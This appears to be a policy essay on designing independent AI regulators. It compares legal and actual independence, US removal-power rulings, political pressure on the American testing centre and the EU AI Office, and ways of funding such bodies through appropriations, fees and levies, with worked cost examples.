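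Politicians who control a regulator's budget can punish it without dismissing anyone, so the source of its money needs as much care as its legal status.

The right to publish matters most for a safety institute, which has little influence beyond its findings. If the institute needs permission to publish, a minister can stop a result from coming out. Some details are dangerous to publish, such as the exact method that got a model to help with a weapon. The law could let a security agency remove those details but not the overall conclusion.

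### Measuring independence on paper

Gilardi's index combines most of these tools into a single score. It has 21 questions in five groups: the agency's head, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its money and organisation, and its regulatory powers. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1. A group's score is the average of its answers, and the final score is the average of the five groups.

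For example, suppose that parliament appoints an agency's head (0.50) to a six-year term (0.80), and that the head can be dismissed only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.67), may not hold another government post (1.00), cannot be reappointed (1.00) and must by law be independent (1.00). These six scores average 0.83, which is the agency's score for that group. The agencies in Gilardi's data scored from 0.21, for Germany's medicines agency, to 0.75, for the Belgian and Italian energy regulators. Ministries that regulated directly scored 0.

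The averaging can hide a serious weakness. If a new law let ministers dismiss the head and the whole board at will, the average for each of those two groups would fall by about 0.11 and the final score by only 0.04, even though the agency might have lost its most important protection. Gilardi accepts that any choice of weights is arbitrary. Hanretty and Koop (2011), in *Measuring Regulators′ Statutory Independence*, found conceptual and methodological flaws in existing indices and built a statistical alternative from data on 175 regulators. Its results still agree fairly closely with Gilardi's.

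A simpler version with one question for each of the six tools is enough to compare two AI bodies. It also includes instructions and publishing, which Gilardi's questions do not cover directly.

| Question | Half mark (0.5) | Full mark (1) | EU AI Office | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the head? | The government acting together | Parliament must agree | 0.5 | 0 |
| Does the head have a fixed term? | Under five years | Five years or more | 0 | 0 |
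| Does the law limit dismissal from the post? | Only by requiring a hearing or an unspecified "cause" | By listing the permitted reasons | 0 | 0 |
| Does the law ban political instructions? | From some politicians | From all politicians | 0.5 | 0 |
| Who controls the budget? | The legislature sets money aside | The body has its own income | 0 | 0.5 |
| Can it publish without permission? | Some findings | All findings, apart from dangerous details | 0 | 0 |

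The AI Office scores 1 out of 6. The European Commission appoints its director, and commissioners can direct the office, although the EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from national governments. CAISSI earns 0.5 because Congress provides $10 million a year for it. The Federal Reserve Board would score at least 3.5, with full marks for appointment, term and budget, but only half a mark for dismissal because the law requires a "cause" without listing the permitted reasons.

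The two AI bodies' scores differ by half a mark, which is too little to rank them. The AI Office's score is more worrying, because the office investigates companies that the Commission can fine, while CAISSI has no binding powers.

### Independence in practice

A regulator can have strong legal protection and still do as politicians wish. Martino Maggetti, a political scientist, therefore measured actual independence separately. He asked, among other things, how often people move between the agency and politics, how often the agency and politicians are in contact, whether parties influence nominations, and how far politicians shape the agency's budget and organisation. He asked similar questions about the companies the agency regulates.

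*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) compared the formal independence of 16 European regulators with their actual independence from politicians. Formal independence explained only about 5% of the differences in actual independence. Sweden's financial regulator had strong legal protection but little independence in practice, while Germany's was more independent than its legal status suggested. The sample is too small to rule out a substantial link, but the result is a good reason not to treat a strong law as proof of independence in practice.

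Older agencies tended to be more independent of politicians, which is a disadvantage for new AI regulators because they will have to make some of their hardest decisions when they are only a few years old. Regulators that were active in European networks tended to be more independent of industry. Gilardi and Maggetti think these networks give regulators expertise, information and possible allies. An AI regulator that regularly compares test results with foreign counterparts might benefit in the same way, and its officials would find it harder to soften a finding that another country could check.

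### *Slaughter* and *Cook*

People designing a regulator in the United States now have fewer legal tools to protect it from political pressure than those in Europe. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the reason Trump gave them was that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

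On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that the president could dismiss Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioners without cause. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld their protection from such dismissal. Dozens of agencies have similar protections, which now look precarious, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

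Roberts relied on three powers of the FTC: writing rules with the force of law, investigating companies and deciding cases against them, and suing on behalf of the United States. He wrote that all three are executive powers, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who use them. An effective AI regulator would probably need at least two of these powers. The dissenting judges listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the exposed agencies, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). Sunstein prefers that agency as the model for an AI commission.

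*Cook* concerned Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump tried to dismiss in August 2025 for mortgage fraud she allegedly committed before taking office. Cook denied the allegation. The Court voted five to four to let her stay in office while her case continues. It upheld the law that lets presidents remove governors only "for cause", because the country's first national banks had also been free of presidential control. The Court also decided that a governor must get notice and a chance to respond, that courts can review the president's reasons, and that "cause" requires something fairly serious. It did not decide whether the fraud allegation would be enough.

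The Federal Reserve is so far the only exception, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Congress cannot use this exception to shelter an AI regulator. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* notes that the opinion forbids Congress to give the Federal Reserve extra regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy". The Federal Reserve could presumably still check the models that banks use, but testing whether frontier models can help with weapons is unrelated to monetary policy.

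#### What the Court left open

The Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials, such as a testing director who answers to a department head. It also did not settle how its ruling applies to specialised courts such as the Tax Court. Civil servants' job protection may face challenges too. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented, predicted "chaos" as lower courts tried to answer such questions.

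A short passage on bodies that only investigate and inform may offer the most useful opening for AI. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, and cited an earlier decision that treated "investigative and informative" powers as different from the power to go to court. Congress could try to create a testing institute that reports to it, with a director whom the president could not dismiss. The institute could not fine a company or stop a release, so a separate regulator would have to act on its findings. No court has yet ruled on such a design, but it would protect the institute's findings from political pressure even if the president controlled the regulator's decisions.

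#### The tools that remain

The Congressional Research Service lists several other options for Congress. It can require the Senate to confirm an agency's leaders, including lower-ranking ones. It can prescribe procedures an agency must follow before it acts. It can require a minimum number of members for a decision, or a majority large enough to need votes from both parties. It can also take back powers it gave an agency when it expected that agency to be independent.

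Requiring a quorum or a large majority can only stop a safety regulator from acting. A president who wanted strict rules would have to win over members of the other party, but one who wanted no rules could dismiss enough members to leave the agency without a quorum. This would benefit companies that wished to avoid regulation. Congress could reduce the problem by writing minimum safety duties into the law, so that they would apply even when the agency could not make a decision.

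*Slaughter* also changes how much power a designer should want to give a regulator. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, worried that the president now also controls the agencies' legislative and judicial powers (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). A regulator that can block a model gives a president influence over every frontier developer, including those that support or criticise the administration. Clear legal criteria for blocking a model, and a quick appeal to a court, would limit the president's opportunity to reward supporters.

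### CAISSI in 2026

CAISI had no law of its own limiting what the administration could do with it. In April 2026, Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became its director. The White House removed him four days into the job. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials had realised he used to work at Anthropic. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, replaced him.

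In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about agreements to test models from Microsoft, Google and xAI, without explanation. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* reports that the link soon led to the centre's site instead. Nothing suggests the agreements ended, but the public could no longer read the department's account of them.

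On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that moved an important part of model testing elsewhere. It told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials then told CAISSI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

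#### The export controls on Anthropic

In mid-June the government used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that only citizens could still use them, and that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Export controls normally stop goods or technology from reaching foreigners, but here they effectively took a product off the market.

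The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, formally made the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to Trump. They included the investor David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its abilities, but neither the test nor the briefing appears to have had much effect. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

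The restrictions may still have been justified, but people outside the government cannot see all the evidence. They cannot tell whether the government acted because the models were too dangerous, because Anthropic's opponents in the White House had won an argument, or both. Developers learned little about what requirements another model would have to meet to stay on the market.

#### After June

Fall left in July after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director. That month, CAISI released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that CAISI (2026) describes as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It also worked with the British institute on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers another Chinese model. By November, however, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according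 to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

Both July reports concerned foreign rivals, which are politically easier to criticise than American companies. Even so, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration's own AI plan had asked CAISI to study them.

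By November officials had asked CAISSI to report informally to a White House office. Trump had also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that such appointments frame model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. In his view, this pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

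#### The case for being close to the president

Others think that being close to decision-makers could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. The export-control episode partly supports them, because the centre's tests had little effect when it was far from the people making the decision. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown that access can help. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer found that AISI appears to have more influence across its government than CAISSI has in Washington. The documents OpenAI and Anthropic published on their newest models at the time listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISSI.

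But Leung's second job is public, and AISI still publishes research. CAISI's new arrangement is informal, so outsiders cannot see what the White House asks for or whether it comments on draft findings. A better arrangement would let CAISI brief the president as often as it liked and give it a legal right to publish the same conclusions. Distance from the White House matters more for a regulator, because the White House could influence its decisions about particular companies instead of just hearing its advice.

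The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would establish CAISSI in law and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy Department, which has national security experience and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A law would make CAISSI harder to abolish, but it would not protect its findings unless Congress included a right to publish them.

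### The EU AI Office and trade pressure

The AI Office faces a different conflict because it is part of the European Commission, which also proposes laws and negotiates trade. If the US government threatened tariffs in response to a case against an American developer, the same commissioners would have to weigh pursuing the case against avoiding the tariffs.

Zenner and Koomen describe how this has affected digital cases outside the AI Act. In 2025, after American tariff threats, the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under its law on the largest digital platforms. Early in 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, personally delayed a fine against Google that competition officials had already prepared. More than 30 civil society organisations called this a capitulation to US pressure.

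These cases show that the European Commission, which the AI Office is part of, will delay a case when the consequences are serious enough. They do not show that anyone has interfered with the AI Office's own work. Officials may also avoid opening awkward cases, which would be much harder to detect. EU law requires national data protection and AI authorities to be independent, but does not require the same of the Commission's own enforcement.

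Commission insiders often defend the arrangement by arguing that policy and enforcement are better kept together, since an official who helped to write a rule should know what it is for. Zenner and Koomen reply that the AI Office and the Commission's platform teams have struggled to coordinate on shared problems such as deepfakes.

#### Proposals to move enforcement out of the Commission

Some proposals would only improve coordination, for example through a taskforce of senior officials, which would need no new law but would leave the same commissioners in charge. A more ambitious plan from CERRE, a Brussels think tank, could move the Commission's powers over platforms and general-purpose models to a new European Digital Agency. CERRE's members include several companies that the agency would regulate.

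The Meroni doctrine, from a 1958 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, is a legal obstacle to an independent EU agency. It allows EU agencies to carry out clearly defined tasks but bars the EU from giving them wide discretion that amounts to making policy. A 2014 judgment relaxed this for powers that the law defines precisely. An agency might therefore be allowed to fine a developer for withholding a document, but deciding whether a model's risk to society is acceptable looks much closer to making policy. That is also why politicians are tempted to interfere in such decisions.

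Zenner and Koomen propose that the EU start with a forum like Britain's DRCF. During the 2028–2034 budget period, it would turn an existing agency that now works on health and digital programmes into an enforcer of digital law, including the rules for general-purpose models. Full independence would come later, through a change to the EU treaties. Starting with an existing agency avoids a long argument about creating one. But the Commission resists giving up powers, and Ireland, where most of the large US platforms have their European base, has resisted central regulators.

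As a smaller reform that could come sooner, the AI Office could publish its recommendation in each major case, with company secrets removed, before commissioners decide. Commissioners could still delay or reject a fine for the sake of a trade deal, but they would have to do so openly.

### Keeping an independent regulator accountable

A perfect score on Gilardi's index would not be a good aim. On the question about reporting to parliament, an agency gets 1 if it owes no report, 0.67 if it sends an annual report for information, and 0.33 if parliament must approve the report. An annual report is worth the slightly lower score because it shows what the agency does, but requiring approval would let politicians punish the agency for an unpopular decision.

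Independence also doesn't guarantee good work. Britain's Financial Services Authority had more than 2,500 staff and was independent in law and practice, as Gilardi and Maggetti point out. It still failed to prevent the 2008 financial crisis, and critics blamed its "light-touch" approach. An independent regulator therefore needs outsiders who can examine its results.

Courts can do part of this. A company should be able to challenge an order, and a court should check whether the regulator followed the law and had evidence for its conclusion. Courts protect the regulator too, as Cook's case shows. But appeals can take years. Google's appeals against a €2.4 billion EU fine ended in 2024, more than seven years after the decision, and the conduct had continued throughout. An AI model would be obsolete long before then, so urgent safety orders should normally stay in force during an appeal, with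 a first hearing within days.

Legislatures can question the regulator's leaders, set its general aims and change its powers. In 2026 members of both American parties tried to find out what was happening at CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish again (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, sent a letter asking for an explanation by 1 September of both directors' departures, the deleted page and the blocked reports. His letter cannot compel an answer, but from January committees under Democratic control will be able to demand documents. Lawmakers should be able to ask about any closed case, but not to press for a particular result in an open one.

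An audit office can check how a regulator spends its money and whether it treats similar companies alike. Because auditors review decisions after the regulator has made them, they have little chance to influence current cases. At an AI regulator, auditors should also examine a sample of the investigations it dropped, since a regulator under pressure is more likely to drop a case than to announce a false result.

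All the other checks are easier when a regulator publishes its reasons. It should explain what evidence it used and why it acted or chose not to, leaving out dangerous details. Politicians who overrule it should have to do the same. Under this rule, the Commerce Department would have had to state in June why it considered the two Anthropic models too dangerous to leave on the market, and whether CAISSI's tests supported that conclusion.

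## Paying for the regulator

Politicians can use money to put pressure on a regulator, and so can companies if the regulator depends on fees they may choose not to pay. A designer therefore has to ask who can reduce its income, since its managers will be reluctant to offend them, and whether that income grows with the workload. The second question is pressing for AI because developers release new models every few months and each may need new tests.

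An appropriation is a sum that a legislature sets aside for a public body, usually for one year. A multi-year settlement fixes the sum for several years. Under a fee per service, a company pays when it applies for something, such as approval of a medicine. A levy is a compulsory charge on every regulated company, whether or not it has applied for anything.

| Way of paying | Who can cut the money | Whom the body comes to depend on | Does income follow workload? |
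|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The legislature, every year | Budget committees and the governing party | Only if politicians notice the extra work |
| Multi-year settlement | The finance ministry at each renewal; often the parent department in between | The finance ministry and the parent department | No, until the next settlement |
| Fee per service | Companies, by applying less; the legislature, by letting the fee law lapse | The companies that apply most often | Closely for applications, but not for investigations |
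| General levy | The legislature, by changing the formula; courts, by annulling it | The largest payers | Yes, if the formula starts from planned costs |
| Mixture | Each payer, but only its own part | Several payers at once | Partly |

### Budgets that politicians set

The American testing centre, CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026), depends on money that Congress approves each year. It received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its budget did not grow in that time, even though models became far more capable.

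Even the centre's $10 million was a maximum. Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to $10,000,000" for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. Officials could apparently have given the centre less without another vote.

The centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for computer projects across the federal government. Transformer reports that the loan covers two years and brought the centre's 2026 funding to about $15 million. Since May 2025 the agency that runs the fund has given priority to full repayment, although it may accept less for urgent cybersecurity work, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). If the centre has to repay the full loan, the money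 will come out of its later budgets.

Britain funds AISI through a multi-year settlement. DSIT (2025), the science department that housed AISI until July 2026, allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years. A body that knows its income four years ahead can sign longer contracts for computing and offer staff more security. But the planned funding does not rise with inflation. At 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy only as much as £55 million did in 2025/26, 16% less than AISI had that year.

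The department based AISI's figure on maintaining current operations. It planned to more than double the yearly budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious science, from £184 million to £400 million over the same period. A flat budget can stay flat for years if nobody revisits it, as with Britain's equality commission, whose budget has not risen since 2012. The settlement is also not entirely firm, because the department kept the right to move money between programmes and called its figures a guide. AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, which could presumably change the figures.

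The loan explains why comparisons of the two institutes differ. At $1.33 to the pound, AISI's £66 million is about $88 million, almost six times the American centre's $15 million, which is the gap Transformer reports. Without the loan, and using AISI's planned £60 million (about $80 million), the gap is eight times. The sixfold gap is based on what the two bodies could spend in 2026, while the eightfold gap is closer to what their governments have committed to over several years.

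Poland's new authority has an even smaller budget. The government plans to spend 278 million zloty on it over ten years, or about €6.5 million a year. That is less than a tenth of AISI's budget, although the authority has to enforce the law as well as study AI.

#### The American budget for 2027

The American centre has support in both parties. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that it "can certainly benefit from more resources". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said she would have supported raising its budget to $100 million a year.

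Politicians have proposed three different amounts for the centre. The AI Security and Innovation Act, the House bill on the centre, would allow $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The White House asked for $28 million for 2027, up from the current $11 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, the amount in the draft law he wrote with Lori Trahan. He offered an amendment for that sum in June but withdrew it, acknowledging that nobody could yet know the right figure.

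The lower figure reflects procedure more than any estimate of the work. The House Appropriations Committee caps the spending that new bills may authorise, and the cap for the centre is $20 million, as Transformer explains. Even that sum would not be guaranteed, because authorising spending only permits Congress to provide the money. A separate appropriations law has to provide it every year.

Congress has not finished the 2027 appropriations bills. The House committee approved its version in May by 32 votes to 28, according to Bloomberg Tax's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026). That bill would give NIST's research programmes $725 million, $119 million less than in 2026, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The Senate committee's bill is larger overall, and the Senate Appropriations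 Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields it supports at NIST and two other science agencies.

Congress had passed none of its regular 2027 spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October. A stopgap law keeps spending largely at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), which cites the Congressional Research Service for military construction. The testing centre has therefore probably started the year on its old budget, although the president wants to more than double it. When a legislature falls behind on its whole budget, it also delays the regulator's, even if no politician opposes an increase.

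The White House request would cut NIST as a whole by 28%, not counting projects that members of Congress chose. The testing centre can draw on NIST's measurement scientists, so it could lose some of their help even if its own budget grew.

### Fees for each review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is an example of a regulator that companies pay to review their own products. A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies so that it could hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. A company now pays more than $4 million to submit a new drug with clinical data, whether or not the FDA approves it. Yearly charges on approved drugs bring in most of the remaining fee revenue. Every five years the agency negotiates its targets with the industry, and Congress has to renew the law or the fees stop.

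The Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Money for extra reviewers probably explains much of the drop, and patients benefited from the faster reviews.

The evidence on safety is mixed. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had more safety problems later, including more withdrawals and serious warnings, than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data in a published reply. A 2005 study by Ernst Berndt and colleagues found no significant rise in safety withdrawals after the fees began.

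Both findings could be right, since hurried decisions on a few drugs might barely change the overall rate. Neither study shows that companies bought approvals. There is better evidence for concern about the deadlines that came with the money, because an official facing a deadline may dismiss a doubt that another month of work would have confirmed. A designer can avoid this by making sure the regulator's income does not depend on deadlines negotiated with the companies that pay it.

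Fees per review also leave some of an AI regulator's work unfunded. If an agent escaped from a test environment before its developer had submitted anything for review, no fee would cover the investigation. The FDA partly solves this problem with yearly fees and public money. By law, it can collect fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a minimum, which stops lawmakers from simply replacing public money with industry money.

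### Hourly bills and yearly charges

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to recover nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates, apart from some activities that Congress exempts. It charges applicants more than $300 an hour for work on their licences. It also charges roughly $5 million a year for each operating reactor, which goes towards general costs such as research and rule-writing.

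Hourly billing matches a regulator's income to its workload better than any other method. An applicant with an unfamiliar or badly documented design pays more because the design takes more work to check. Similarly, an AI developer with weak safety evidence would pay for the extra tests its model needs. The disadvantage is that applicants are billed for every hour of scrutiny and complain about the total. In 2024, Congress lowered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hourly rate for companies developing advanced reactors. In May 2025, an executive order told the commission to set deadlines for licensing decisions and enforce them by capping the hourly fees it can recover. Once a review reaches its cap, the regulator bears the cost of any further questions, which gives it a reason to stop asking them.

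The yearly charge has a different weakness. When a reactor closes, much of the NRC's general work stays the same, so the remaining reactors each pay more. With more than 90 reactors, one closure adds about 1% to each of the other bills. If five AI developers shared a regulator's costs equally and one left, the other four would each pay 25% more. Congress limited the NRC's yearly charge per reactor to its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation, and an AI levy with so few payers would need a similar limit even more.

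Industry fees have not made the NRC's budget independent of Congress either, which still decides each year how much the agency may spend. The fees reimburse the Treasury. This keeps elected politicians responsible for the total, but an administration or Congress that wants a weaker regulator can still cut its budget, even though taxpayers would save little.

### The EU's levy on large platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the European Commission supervises services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and has charged them an annual levy for the cost since 2023. The AI Act contains no comparable levy on developers of general-purpose models, so the AI Office relies on the EU budget.

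The Commission divides its estimated costs for the coming year by the number of services to get a basic amount, according to the regulation reproduced on European Commission pages. It then adjusts that amount for each service's number of users. If the costs were €50 million and there were 25 services, the basic amount would be €2 million, and a service with twice the average number of users would pay about €4 million. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income, according to the European Commission (2023). The money is set aside for this supervision.

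A regulator can raise money faster than it can hire staff. The European Commission charged companies €58.2 million in 2024 to cover its costs in 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). It recruited 80 people in 2025, later than planned. The €15.7 million surplus will count towards the costs for 2027, so the companies should benefit. For 2026 the Commission charged €54.8 million, and every company paid on time, including those that were suing over the fee.

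The same accounts are one of the few public records of what digital supervision costs. Staff equivalent to about 138 full-time employees cost €21.2 million, or about €153,000 each, and contractors, IT and other items cost another €21.4 million. At the same average, the AI Office's more than 125 staff would cost at least €19 million a year.

#### The challenge in court

Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the bills. The judges accepted that the companies had to pay, but found that EU law required the Commission to adopt its method for counting users as a general rule, not attach it to each company's bill. The method relied on data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025) describes the method as "an essential and indispensable element" of the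 fee. The judges left the bills in force for at most 12 months after the judgments become final, so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

The victory changed little for the companies, and both cases are now under appeal. According to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026), eleven cases over the fee were open by March 2026, and the newer ones, including claims by Google and Amazon, challenge how the Commission counts users and calculates group-wide profits. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports that Meta expected to pay about €11 million for 2024. That is close to a fifth of all the fees charged that year, but very little for a company of Meta's size. Companies probably sue over such sums partly because the same arguments may help them against other rules.

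One of Meta and TikTok's objections was that the levy falls on profitable companies while rivals with many users and no profits escape it, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle* (2025). This objection is serious for AI because a developer can go for years spending more on computing than it earns. Under a cap based on profit, such a company would pay nothing, however dangerous its models were. A levy on AI developers should therefore be based on revenue.

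### New York's charge on AI developers

New York has passed what may be the first levy designed specifically for frontier AI. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The state's Department of Financial Services will charge them "in pro rata shares" for all the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. A large developer that doesn't pay its share may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York.

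The department has set up an office called DIGIT to run the law and has told large developers to register by the start of January, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers can expect to pay the charge, but the law gives no amount, cap or floor, and no formula for the shares. "Pro rata" could mean in proportion to revenue, users or the number of models, and the choice could move millions of dollars in charges from one company to another. Given the EU cases, the office would be wise to set the method in a published regulation before it sends the first bill.

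The department already charges banks and insurers for their supervision. Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense* describes its proposal to charge cryptocurrency companies four times a year according to size, plus a final bill. But many firms share the cost of banking supervision, while the RAISE Act covers only a handful.

The state's new evaluation centre at Binghamton University instead started with $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Donations can start a programme quickly, but donors may not give again. The centre will help to review developers' safety frameworks, so it should publish the names of its donors and take nothing from the companies it reviews.

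### A worked levy

If the developers subject to a levy earned $100 billion a year in total, an AI regulator that employed 160 specialists at $1 million each would spend $160 million on them, or 0.16% of that revenue. At $250,000 each, they would cost $40 million, or 0.04%. The two figures make a useful range, but what a public body can and should pay is a separate question.

Specialists also need support staff, offices and computers. The example below adds 80 lawyers, managers, security staff and administrators at $200,000 each. It allows $180,000 per person for IT, contractors and other running costs, which is roughly what the European Commission spends for each of its platform supervisors. The $40 million for computing is a guess, because the cost depends on how many models the regulator tests and how hard it tries to bring out their hidden abilities.

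| Yearly cost | Specialists at $250,000 | Specialists at $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 160 specialists | $40m | $160m |
| 80 other staff | $16m | $16m |
| Running costs for 240 people | $43m | $43m |
| Computing for tests | $40m | $40m |
| Total | $139m | $259m |
| Share of $100bn revenue | 0.14% | 0.26% |

Quadrupling the specialists' pay nearly doubles the total. Doubling the computing budget would add 0.04 percentage points to the levy at either pay level. Even the cheaper version costs more than Obernolte's $100 million for the American testing centre, but it would also pay for lawyers and investigators, which a testing centre has less need for.

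Developers could easily afford either version, but keeping the regulator's income steady is harder with so few of them. The next table shows the rate they would have to pay if the regulator's costs stayed the same.

| Situation | Specialists at $250,000 | Specialists at $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| All developers pay in proportion to revenue | 0.14% | 0.26% |
| A developer with half the revenue leaves | 0.28% | 0.52% |
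| Total revenue falls by 30% | 0.20% | 0.37% |

In the cheaper version, the developer with half the revenue would pay about $70 million, which is 0.14% of its $50 billion in sales but half of the regulator's income. If it withheld payment for a year during a court case, the money would make little difference to the developer, but the regulator might have to dismiss half its staff. Everybody at the regulator could work this out, so the developer would not need to make a threat.

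If each company's payment were capped at a third of the levy, the largest developer would pay 0.09% of its revenue, while its smaller rivals would pay 0.19% to make up the difference. It would be fairer for public money to fill that gap, which would cost taxpayers about $23 million a year in this example.

A fall in developers' revenue is easier to manage if the levy is based on the regulator's costs, as in the EU. If the law fixed the rate at 0.14%, a 30% fall in revenue would leave the regulator about $42 million short, possibly just as struggling developers were trying to cut spending on their own safety teams. A fixed rate also works badly in a boom, because the regulator's income would double with developers' revenue even if its workload did not.

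### Protecting the money

An AI regulator is best funded by a mixture of a levy on developers and a smaller public grant, fixed for several years. The levy could pay for supervising developers, and the grant could pay for research and for investigating dangers that nobody has submitted for review. If the public paid a quarter of the cheaper version, losing the largest payer would cut the regulator's income by 38% instead of 50%. Lawmakers should still approve the regulator's total spending, so that it cannot grow without limit at the companies' expense.

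The law should contain the formula for the levy, including how officials measure revenue and what happens when a company disputes the figure. The definition of revenue needs care, because Google's parent company earns most of its money from products other than AI models. A levy on all its revenue would make it pay most of the total, but a levy on AI revenue alone would encourage it to record AI sales under other products. Politicians can still cut funding that is set by a formula. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve up to a limit set in law, and in 2025 Congress cut that limit from 12% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses to 6.5%. But Congress had to pass a law to do it, which is harder than letting a yearly budget stagnate.

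Companies should pay into a common pool, preferably collected by the tax authority instead of the regulator. Staff who examine a model would then have no reason to know whether its developer had paid. The regulator would decide how much testing each model needed and spend the pool accordingly. This would avoid the problem that damaged credit ratings, where agencies won more work by giving better ratings.

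A cap on fees protects small developers and the companies that remain after a large one leaves. In the example, if the largest developer left, fees capped at 0.4% of revenue would still cover the cheaper regulator's budget but leave the more expensive one $59 million short. A floor on funding protects the regulator. It could combine a minimum public contribution, as in the FDA's law, with a reserve of about six months' spending, enough to replace the largest payer's share for a year. Basing fees on companies' average revenue over three years would also help, because a 30% fall in revenue in one year would lower the average by only 10%.

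The regulator's income should not depend on what it decides or how quickly. A developer should pay the same fee whether its model passes or fails, and the regulator should not lose fees for taking longer over a difficult case. Fines should go to the treasury, because a regulator that kept them would have a reason to prefer large penalties to getting problems fixed early.

Ordinary accounts would show several signs of trouble. The regulator should publish the share of its income from its largest payer, the number of models it examined and the money it spent on each. If the number of models rises for three years while the budget stays flat, the regulator is probably testing each model less thoroughly. A large surplus, like the one in the EU's accounts, usually means recruitment has fallen behind. If an unusual number of favourable decisions come in the last weeks before a deadline, somebody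 should re-examine a sample of them, as Carpenter and colleagues did for medicines.

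## Hiring and keeping technical staff

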